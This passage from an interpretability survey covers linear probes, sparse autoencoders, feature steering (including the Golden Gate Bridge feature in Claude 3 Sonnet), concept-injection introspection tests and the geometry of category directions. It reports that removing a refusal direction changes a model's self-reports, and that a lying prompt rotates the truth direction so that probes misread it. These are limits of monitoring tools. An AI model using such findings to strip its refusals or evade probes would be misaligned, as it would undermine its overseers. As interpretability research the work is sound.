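| Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Linear probe | 92.5% | 51.2% | 9.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 94.3% | 82.0% | 68.5% |

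A direction that measured only phrase length would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The first two methods scored very close to this, so their directions had almost nothing to do with grammatical number. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training examples, would not have revealed the problem, because both methods would have scored over 92% on it.

CARE, the method Karlekar and colleagues propose, also learns from labels for the setting (here, simple or longer phrases). It trains one direction shared by all settings and, for each setting, a separate correction at right angles to that direction. The shared direction can then be used alone in a setting the method hasn't seen. On a new collection of 400 prompts, CARE's shared direction for harmful requests was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best other method.

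This is a large improvement but not a complete solution. In a test on harmful requests in another model, with the association reversed, the shared direction in one layer was right only 44.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. CARE also depends on someone suspecting the misleading property and labelling it, and nobody would have supplied those labels for yellow objects that aren't bananas until a lemon had been misclassified.

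### Readable but not used

The two-unit example shows how a probe can read a property correctly even though the network doesn't use it. The direction (3, −1) separated the six original pictures perfectly. Suppose the network computes only one output from this layer, with weights (1, 3). This output is 6, 4 and 11 for the bananas and 3, 10 and 8 for the others, so both groups average 7. A step along (3, −1) changes the output by 1 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 0, so the output doesn't depend on the direction the probe found.

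Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found such cases in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Probes on these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as probes on networks trained on mixed tenses.

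Most of that information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, accuracy fell to 61–63%. But networks can also retain information from their own training that is useless for the task. Ravichander and colleagues set an artificial task in which the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter, and they inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, perhaps because they had less capacity.

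The pictures with conflicting shape and texture give a similar result. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested a version of AlexNet that chose shape over texture only 37.5% of the time. Linear probes on its last convolutional layer identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Shape was harder to read in later layers. So a network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may still carry information about the cat's outline through most of its layers, and lose or ignore it near the end.

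The sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measure is better evidence that the model uses a direction than a probe's accuracy is, because it would be zero for the unused banana direction. But it only describes the effect of very small steps, and a step along an entangled direction also changes other properties. A more direct test is to add a larger amount of the direction while the model runs and see how its output changes.

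## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: finding directions without labels

The direction for stripes came from photographs that people had sorted, and that method can't find a property nobody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary, and they work out what the directions represent only after training.

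### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the activation vector that an input produces in some layer. For each direction in the dictionary, the first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and replaces a negative result with zero:

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

This is the activation of feature i. ("Feature" in this section means a direction in the dictionary, together with the unit that computes its activation.) The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction d_i by its activation and adds up the results:

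x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the sum is from the original vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with total activation. It multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

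The two-neuron example of superposition, with directions (0.5, 0.87) for a cat, (0.5, −0.87) for a car and (−1, 0) for a banana, shows why the penalty matters. A picture of a cat produces the vector (0.5, 0.87), which is 1 × cat. But 2 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × banana gives the same vector, because the three directions add up to zero. Both sums have a reconstruction error of zero, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the sum that contains only a cat.

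The penalty also makes activations too low. If only the cat feature is active, with activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. With λ = 0.1, this is lowest at f = 0.95 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

Training produces directions without labels, so to find out that one stands for cats, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. When there are millions of features, they usually have a language model write the descriptions, then test whether each description predicts which other passages activate the feature.

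### A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Earlier work had used much smaller models. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

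Nearly all the text passages that most strongly activated one feature in the largest dictionary were about the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English removed, this feature had the highest average activation of all in every case. It also activated for pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Anthropic reports similar features for cities, people and chemical elements. Few features were copies of single neurons. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

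The name describes the feature's strong activations better than its weak ones, which also occur for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted the name. The fit was very good for strong activations and worse for weaker ones. They reply that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. They found it harder to measure how often the feature stays inactive on passages about the bridge.

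For a few features, the researchers also tried the labelled method, subtracting the activations for contrasting examples. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and most didn't change the model's behaviour as intended. But they used only one or a few examples of each kind, so the comparison is weak evidence about directions computed from hundreds.

### Turning a feature up and down

The name so far rests on correlation, like the name of the 2012 cat neuron. Steering tests whether the rest of the model uses the direction. To hold feature i at a chosen activation T, the program adds

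(T − f_i) d_i

to the model's activations as it runs. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activation, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, nicknamed Golden Gate Claude, whose replies began to focus on the bridge.

Adding a feature's direction seems able to do more than make related words more likely. The evidence for this is clearer for a feature that activates on computer code that adds numbers than for the bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a function that multiplies two numbers and asked for its output for 1 and 2. Sonnet answered 2. When they held the addition feature at five times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. Making words about addition more likely would not alone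 produce the 3, so the direction seems to affect an intermediate step of the calculation. Another feature activates on many kinds of programming error. When they held it at a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its fault.

Activations of five or ten times the maximum never occur naturally, so these results show how a direction can affect the model's output rather than how it usually does. Setting a feature to zero is a better test of its usual role. Templeton and colleagues did this for a prompt in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two features that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. Features for the words "be" and "alone" had some of the highest average activations but mattered less, so a feature's activation is an unreliable guide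 to its importance.

Steering also can't show that a direction is a unit the model itself uses. Adding a mixture of the bridge direction and an unrelated one would probably make the model talk about bridges too, so several dictionaries of directions could pass the same test.

### Asking whether the model notices

In a newer kind of experiment, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed directions for chosen concepts, added them to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms. *Introspection or entropy?* notes that the 20% is for the best choice of layer and strength.

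A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, which is how often the model reports an injected thought when nobody has added one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured both in the open model Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts:

| Version of the model | Strength of the added direction | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
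| After post-training | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training | 4 | 39.0% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model said yes about equally often whether or not there was anything to detect. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last row shows the result of deleting a direction that makes the model refuse requests. The researchers suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. They also trained a single constant vector. Adding it to Gemma's activations raised the hit rate by about 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts without causing false alarms.

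Adding any direction might push the model towards "yes", and the absence of false alarms can't rule this out because the trials that measure them have no added direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test by Godet in which steering another model, Mistral-22B, made "yes" more likely by a similar amount for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" But Godet also found above-chance detection in a task with no yes-or-no answer. In Gemma, the researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and steered in both directions along the difference between them. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of two opposite pushes could trigger it. A bias towards "yes" may therefore explain some of the hits, but probably not all.

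In the proposed two-stage mechanism, some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, are active by default and make the answer "No" more likely. In the layers just after the added direction, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" respond to different disturbances and lower the gates' activations. If these fall far enough, the model answers "Yes". When the researchers restored the most important gates to their usual activations while a concept was present, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving the gates their lowered activations when no concept was present raised detection to at most 25.1%, so the gates are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

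Naming the concept depends largely on parts of the model other than the gates. In a test that made the model name a concept whether or not it had detected one, restoring the gates lowered its success only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming is also less surprising than detection, because adding a direction for bread in a late layer can make the word "bread" likely without any self-monitoring. The same paper discusses work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models often detect a disturbance and then make up what it was. These experiments support the claim that a model can detect disturbances in its activations more strongly than the claim that the added direction is its concept of bread.

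### Different dictionaries for the same model

The size of a dictionary affects which features it contains. One "San Francisco" feature in Sonnet's smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also contained features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as several for earthquakes.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary tended to have a feature for a concept only if the concept was common enough in the training text. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which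 left about 12 million working features.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in these weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart lay within about 46 degrees of it in both the encoder and the decoder. The pairs shared only 42% of their features for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. The unshared features were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Overlap increased with longer training, and with using the sparsity penalty instead of keeping a fixed number of activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude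 that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a list of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. This is more favourable than the 30% and 42% but not directly comparable, because the models and dictionaries differed and here only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, and deleting them did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

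Individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. The region may therefore be a fact about the model even if the individual directions are not. This reduces the doubt about chance, but it also means that some readable features are each only one of several equally good ways to describe the same activations.

### Random controls and simple rivals

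Sparse autoencoders can find readable features even in a language model that hasn't been trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They scored each feature by whether a language model could use the feature's description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were similar whether its weights were trained or random. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

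One possible explanation for easily described features in random networks is that text is already sparse, since any given word is usually absent, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and requires no learning. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models but not in the random ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is hard to explain this way, because random weights would be unlikely to link a Greek description of the bridge with a photograph of it.

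Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made the autoencoder partly random. In some versions the dictionary's directions stayed at or near their random starting values, and in another the encoder's weights did. The versions scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on standard tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
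|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Picking out known properties | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Near" allowed a good deal of learning, since a direction could turn about 37 degrees from where it started. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a method has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. For comparison, Sonnet's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so they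 missed up to about a third, which could matter to the model's behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders have also lost to simpler methods at steering. In *AxBench* (2025), even simple baselines were better at making a model's responses bring in a given concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, based on tests with Gemma-2-9b-it and labels from Stack Exchange forums. The dispute matters most to people who want to control a model, because a direction could be part of how a model works and still be a poor tool for controlling it.

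### Whether a complete catalogue would be enough

Better training might remove many of these problems. But Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that even a complete catalogue of features might not describe a model. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts the stronger assumption that everything a network computes works through such directions and that each has a meaning people can read. Plans to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one depend on this stronger assumption.

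Smith objects that the world has no fixed set of simple concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with enough capacity might learn nine features, one for each combination such as "red circle", instead of the simpler six. With still more capacity, it could learn one feature for every training example, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them.

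A feature may also have a clear function inside the network but no meaning in terms of the model's input or output. Many computer programs count how many times they have repeated a step. If a feature did this in a network, the texts that activated it most might have nothing visible in common. Even when a feature is correctly named "Arabic text", it may be unclear whether it depends on the alphabet alone or also on grammar.

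Smith's most far-reaching objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without containing any part that states it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because its search through many possible continuations favours it. The program records its choice somewhere but may have no feature for the reason. Not all knowledge can depend on inner statements, because the system would also have to know how to use each statement, and if that knowledge needed its own statement, the regress would never end.

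Templeton and colleagues take the 40% of London boroughs for which they found no feature as a sign that the model has many more features than they found. On Smith's view, Sonnet might instead be able to list a borough without having a direction for it. Templeton and colleagues partly agree, since they point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for New York State would together identify New York City. The chess example is weaker evidence about language models, which aren't built with a search procedure like AlphaZero's. The circuit that detects added concepts is more relevant. A catalogue would list its hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, but no small group of them is necessary for detection, and the list alone wouldn't show that they work by lowering the activations of a few gates.

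Smith still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploring a model. Researchers needed only one good feature to show that Sonnet uses a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. They would have to know that a catalogue of features is missing nothing important before they could use it to certify a model as safe.

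## Animal, mammal, cat: how a language model arranges categories

A sparse autoencoder may have separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "cat". But every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so if directions represent these categories, the directions may be related too. Researchers have worked out what the relation should be and looked for it in real models. Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the informal idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

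### The origin in word vectors

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in text. Some directions in the vector space correspond to properties such as gender and nationality. The step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so king − man + woman is near queen.

One pair of words isn't enough to determine what such a step means. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the step from "king" to "queen" could also lead from words starting with "k" to words starting with "q", or from one playing card to the next lower one. A direction computed from many pairs is less ambiguous.

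*On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) found that the vectors for words in a category all extend the same way along one shared direction, which carries the most general information about the category. Further directions carry information specific to individual words.

### Why "animal" needs a length

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, which works much like the last step of the fruit network. The model turns the text so far into a vector ℓ and has a fixed vector g(y) for each token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to e^(ℓ · g(y)), so the log odds of two tokens are

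log [P(cat) / P(dog)] = ℓ · (g(cat) − g(dog))

Adding a vector v to ℓ changes these log odds by v · (g(cat) − g(dog)).

For gender, researchers can subtract the vectors of paired words such as "king" and "queen". "Is an animal" has no such pairs, because "cat" has no non-animal counterpart. Park and colleagues therefore define the animal vector v by its effect. Adding v must make animal words more likely relative to other words, without changing the odds between any two animal words, such as "cat" and "dog". This requires v · g(cat) = v · g(dog), so all animal words have the same score along v. By the same argument, all other words share a lower score. Park and colleagues move the origin so that this lower score is zero.

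So far v is only a direction, since 2v would meet the same conditions. But the shared score provides a natural length, which is how far the animal words extend along the direction. With that length,

v · g(y) = ‖v‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it isn't

Vectors for different categories can then be added and subtracted, which would be meaningless if each could have any length.

To estimate v, let m be the average of the category's word vectors and C⁺ the (pseudo-)inverse of their covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which the words vary a lot. Then

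u = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖ and v = (u · m) u

so u gives the direction and u · m the length.

### The step from animal to mammal

Suppose a model has only four words, with vectors in three dimensions. Let the animal vector be (2, 0, 0), the mammal vector (2, 2, 0) and the cat vector (2, 2, 2).

| Word | Its vector | Animal score | Mammal score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
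| dog | (2, 2, −4) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| sparrow | (2, −2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every member of a category has the same score, equal to the squared length of the category's vector, and every other word scores zero. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. The step from mammal to cat is (0, 0, 2), which is at right angles to both the animal vector and the step from animal to mammal.

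Park and colleagues prove that these right angles follow whenever vectors that fit their definition exist. The step from animal to mammal makes mammals more likely relative to other animals, and the animal vector must not affect those odds. The proof also depends on measuring angles in a space where concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, are at right angles. To get an approximation of this space, Park and colleagues "whiten" the model's original word vectors γ(y):

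g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

Whitening makes the word vectors vary equally in every direction. This changes the angles between them, but a matching change to ℓ keeps the model's predictions the same. Without whitening, the right angles between categories and subcategories disappear.

### Sibling categories as corners

Mammals, birds and fish are sibling categories under animal. If their words were at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, any push that made fish more likely relative to mammals would also make birds more likely relative to mammals. With a second dimension, a push can favor fish without changing the balance between mammals and birds. For example, if mammal words are at (0, 0), bird words at (2, 0) and fish words at (1, 2), a push of (0, 1) adds 2 to the score for fish and nothing to the other two.

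If a model can freely set the probabilities of k sibling categories, the categories' vectors must be the corners of a simplex, the simplest shape with k corners. This is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the three categories are kinds of animal, each side of the triangle is the difference between two of their vectors, so the whole triangle is at right angles to the animal vector.

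*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work in which an image classifier's categories converged on the corners of a simplex in the last layer. Later studies derived a similar structure for language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of labelling.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. Their main model was Gemma-2B, whose word vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then scored the remaining members and a set of random words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The remaining members scored close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the remaining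 members also scored close to 0. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

They also calculated how adding a contrast between two categories would change the log odds of word pairs:

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast between narrower categories | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

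A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The changes in the last column are small on average, but they vary between word pairs with a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5. A shift of 1.2 multiplies the odds by more than three, so the vector often affects the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile, but it doesn't consistently favour either group.

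The right angles appeared too. Across WordNet, the cosine between a category's vector and the step to a subcategory was close to 0.

### The objection from random words

Golechha and colleagues argue that these right angles and simplices would appear almost anywhere. They found similar shapes in made-up categories of about 100 random words each, and in animal categories even when the model's word vectors were random and untrained.

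Part of the explanation is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. In n dimensions, the cosine between two of them averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes word vectors closer to right angles.

The right angles also arise partly because a subcategory shares its words with the larger category. Suppose three unrelated words, "dog", "sandwich" and "running", are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and "dog" is treated as a subcategory of the three. The average of all three is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the step from there to "dog" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so they are at right angles even though the grouping is meaningless.

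Park and colleagues added controls in a later version of their paper. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines were far from 0. This control is weak because, for any two vectors of equal length at right angles, the step from one to the other has a cosine of −0.71 with the first. The result therefore shows only that a category's vector has something in common with its parent's, and shared words would be enough to cause that.

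A better control used a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that some words behind the mammal vector were missing from the animal vector. With shuffled word vectors, the cosine fell to around −0.2, about nine standard deviations from 0 for random vectors, but with the real word vectors it stayed close to 0. The missing mammals must therefore resemble the remaining animals, and high dimensions or shared words can't explain this.

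This answers the objection about right angles but not the one about simplices, because almost any small set of points in 2,048 dimensions forms the corners of a simplex. Park and colleagues reply that their theory also predicts that a category's words gather at its corner, but the words do so only roughly.

The objectors had also found that the vectors for joy and sadness were at right angles, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. A co-author of the original paper replied under an earlier version of the objection, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and calculated a cosine of 0.22 for the two. That value fits the theory, since joy and sadness are siblings that share an "emotion" component, and some texts make both kinds of word more likely. But it also means that adding the vector for joy isn't the same as subtracting the vector for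 sadness.

### Text statistics as the cause

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the right angles, if they are real, than a special mechanism for hierarchies. They may come from how often words appear together in text. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. According to the paper's fitted curve, a category and its direct subcategory, such as "animal" and "bird", appear together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. The figure is about 1.2 for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", and barely above 1 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

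From this assumption, they prove that the main directions of variation among word vectors split a hierarchy from coarse to fine. In a small hierarchy of organisms, one direction separates animals from plants, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma-2B's output vectors, for many hierarchies besides organisms. They then built word vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test. The difference between a subcategory's vector and the larger category's vector was again nearly at right angles to the larger category's vector.

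The arrangement could result from counting which words occur together, but it still contains information about categories, and a model may use it.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Park and colleagues' method works only in the last layer, and only for single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked at earlier layers in four models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For prompts such as "Tokyo is part of", they approximated how the activations at "Tokyo" determine the later activations for "Japan". They then ran this approximation in reverse to get a direction for each larger category.

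In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent category 75% of the time. Adding the direction for a new parent and subtracting the old one made the model prefer the new parent 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. In one case, the directions were right at one level and wrong at the next, placing the dolphin among the cetaceans but then under fish instead of mammals.

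The researchers could not always steer a hierarchy that they could read. For organisms, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified the parent 80% of the time, but steering worked only 12% of the time. The researchers could often use directions computed from one domain to read the hierarchy in another, but those directions were much worse at changing the model's answers there.

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing one level of a hierarchy changes the levels above it. They edited the activations for Tiberias, a city in Israel, to make the model place it in Morocco. The model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia, although the edit used only the directions for the two countries. Across all edits meant to move a place to another continent, the country changed 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. Since the continent changed more often than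 the country, the model can't always have derived the continent from the new country.

### Days of the week and other curves

Some categories have an order that a single direction can't represent. If the days of the week were points numbered 1 to 7 along a line, Sunday would be six steps from Monday, though it comes just before it. On a circle, each day can be next to both its neighbours:

day k = (cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

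If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, moving forward one day is a turn of about 51 degrees, and seven turns lead back to the same day. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported such a circle in language models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* cites their work as evidence that some concepts are inherently multi-dimensional.

Two directions describe the plane that contains the circle, but neither alone stands for "Tuesday" or for "later in the week". Text statistics may also explain the circle. Nava and Wyart describe related work in which smoothly varying properties, such as a month's season or a city's position, produce circles and maps.

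Other curves are less regular. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a model that used manifolds, which are smooth and possibly curved sets of activations, for a counting task. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports curved structures in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B for questions that the model reliably got wrong. No single direction separated the activations for true and false statements well, so the difference between their means was a poor summary.

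### Features that lean towards each other

Even where straight directions work, they needn't be independent. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, computed 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, in the middle layers of two Llama models. The three main components accounted for more than 45% of the directions' total variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been at right angles to each other, any three of them would have accounted for about 9%.

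This overlap affected the models' answers. When the researchers added the "beautiful" direction to the activations for "piano" and asked whether a piano was soft or hard, "soft" became more likely. Side effects like this tended to be larger when the two directions were closer. The larger model had smaller side effects, but the intended effect was also smaller.

A direction that changes softness as well as beauty isn't a pure representation of beauty by Park and colleagues' definition. But people also tend to rate beautiful things as soft, so the change in softness may be part of how the model represents beauty.

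### Directions that turn

A direction can also depend on the layer and on the rest of the text. Yang and colleagues computed the direction from false statements to true ones under two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, at right angles by the middle layers, and nearly opposite by the later ones. A probe trained on a late layer with the honest prompt would therefore tend to classify true statements as false when the model had been told to lie.

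The direction from left to right also turned when the model had to describe a scene from another person's position. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Copying the activity of a few of them from the lying runs into the honest ones reproduced much of the turn and of the change in answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the turn and the lying have a common cause, but they do not conclude that the turn produces the lie.

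A conversation can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) in which a model at first represented some statements as false, then represented them as true as the context grew. These experiments show that a direction found in one layer, with one kind of prompt, needs testing before anyone uses it in other layers or with other prompts. They don't show that a cat direction turns, because none of them involved categories like "cat".

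### What "the direction for cat" can mean

In the four-word example, two vectors could have that name. The full cat vector, (2, 2, 2), is also the difference between "cat" and "chair". Adding it to the model's activations raises the score of "cat" by 12 and leaves the other three words unchanged. The step from mammal to cat, (0, 0, 2), points the same way as the difference between "cat" and "dog". Adding it raises "cat" by 4 and lowers "dog" by 8. The comparison a researcher makes determines which vector they find, as it did with the bananas and the lemon. Park and colleagues suggest that methods such as sparse autoencoders should target the steps, because the full vectors for related categories overlap strongly.

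Both vectors concern the word the model is about to produce, which may not be "cat" even when the text is about a cat. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *Concept Component Analysis*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's final activations are approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of concepts, given the text so far. One condition is that the text leaves little doubt about which concepts apply. On this account, the part of the activations due to "cat" reflects how probable it is that the text involves a cat, not how typical the cat is. Park and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish typical from untypical members either, since it requires every animal word to have the same animal score.

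A claim about the direction for cat is clear only if it specifies the layer, the prompts, the comparison and how the angles are measured. Such a claim can then mean that cats score higher than other things along the direction, and that adding the direction makes the model more likely to write about cats. But the direction doesn't hold everything the model has learned about cats. For example, the fact that cats are mammals depends on how the cat vector is related to the mammal vector, so the cat vector alone can't express it.

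## People and models sorting the same objects

Under Park and colleagues' definition, every animal word has the same animal score, but people don't treat all members of a category equally. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. If a model's categories resemble human ones, it should group the same objects together and perhaps rank them in the same order. Researchers can test this without first choosing a neuron or direction to examine.

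### Typical and untypical members

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how typical various things were of their categories, meaning how good an example each one was. People rated an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as much less typical. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg then studied cases where people are unsure whether something belongs to a category, such as whether a Band-Aid is clothing. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, put these ratings into machine-readable form, with 1,049 items in 34 categories.

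In Rosch's prototype theory, a category is organised around its most typical members, not around features that all members share equally. In exemplar theory, people store individual instances and compare new things with those. The two theories can lead to different predictions. Suppose a shopper has only seen bananas with a ripeness of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a ten-point scale, and the average is 5. A banana at 5 matches the average prototype exactly, but it is unlike any banana the shopper has seen. If the shopper stores instances, a banana at 2 should seem more typical.

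### The odd one out

Unlike typicality ratings, the odd-one-out task doesn't need a category name such as "bird". In an example from *VICE* (2022), people decide which two of a suit, a flamingo and a car are most similar, and the third is the odd one out. The third object changes which similarities are relevant.

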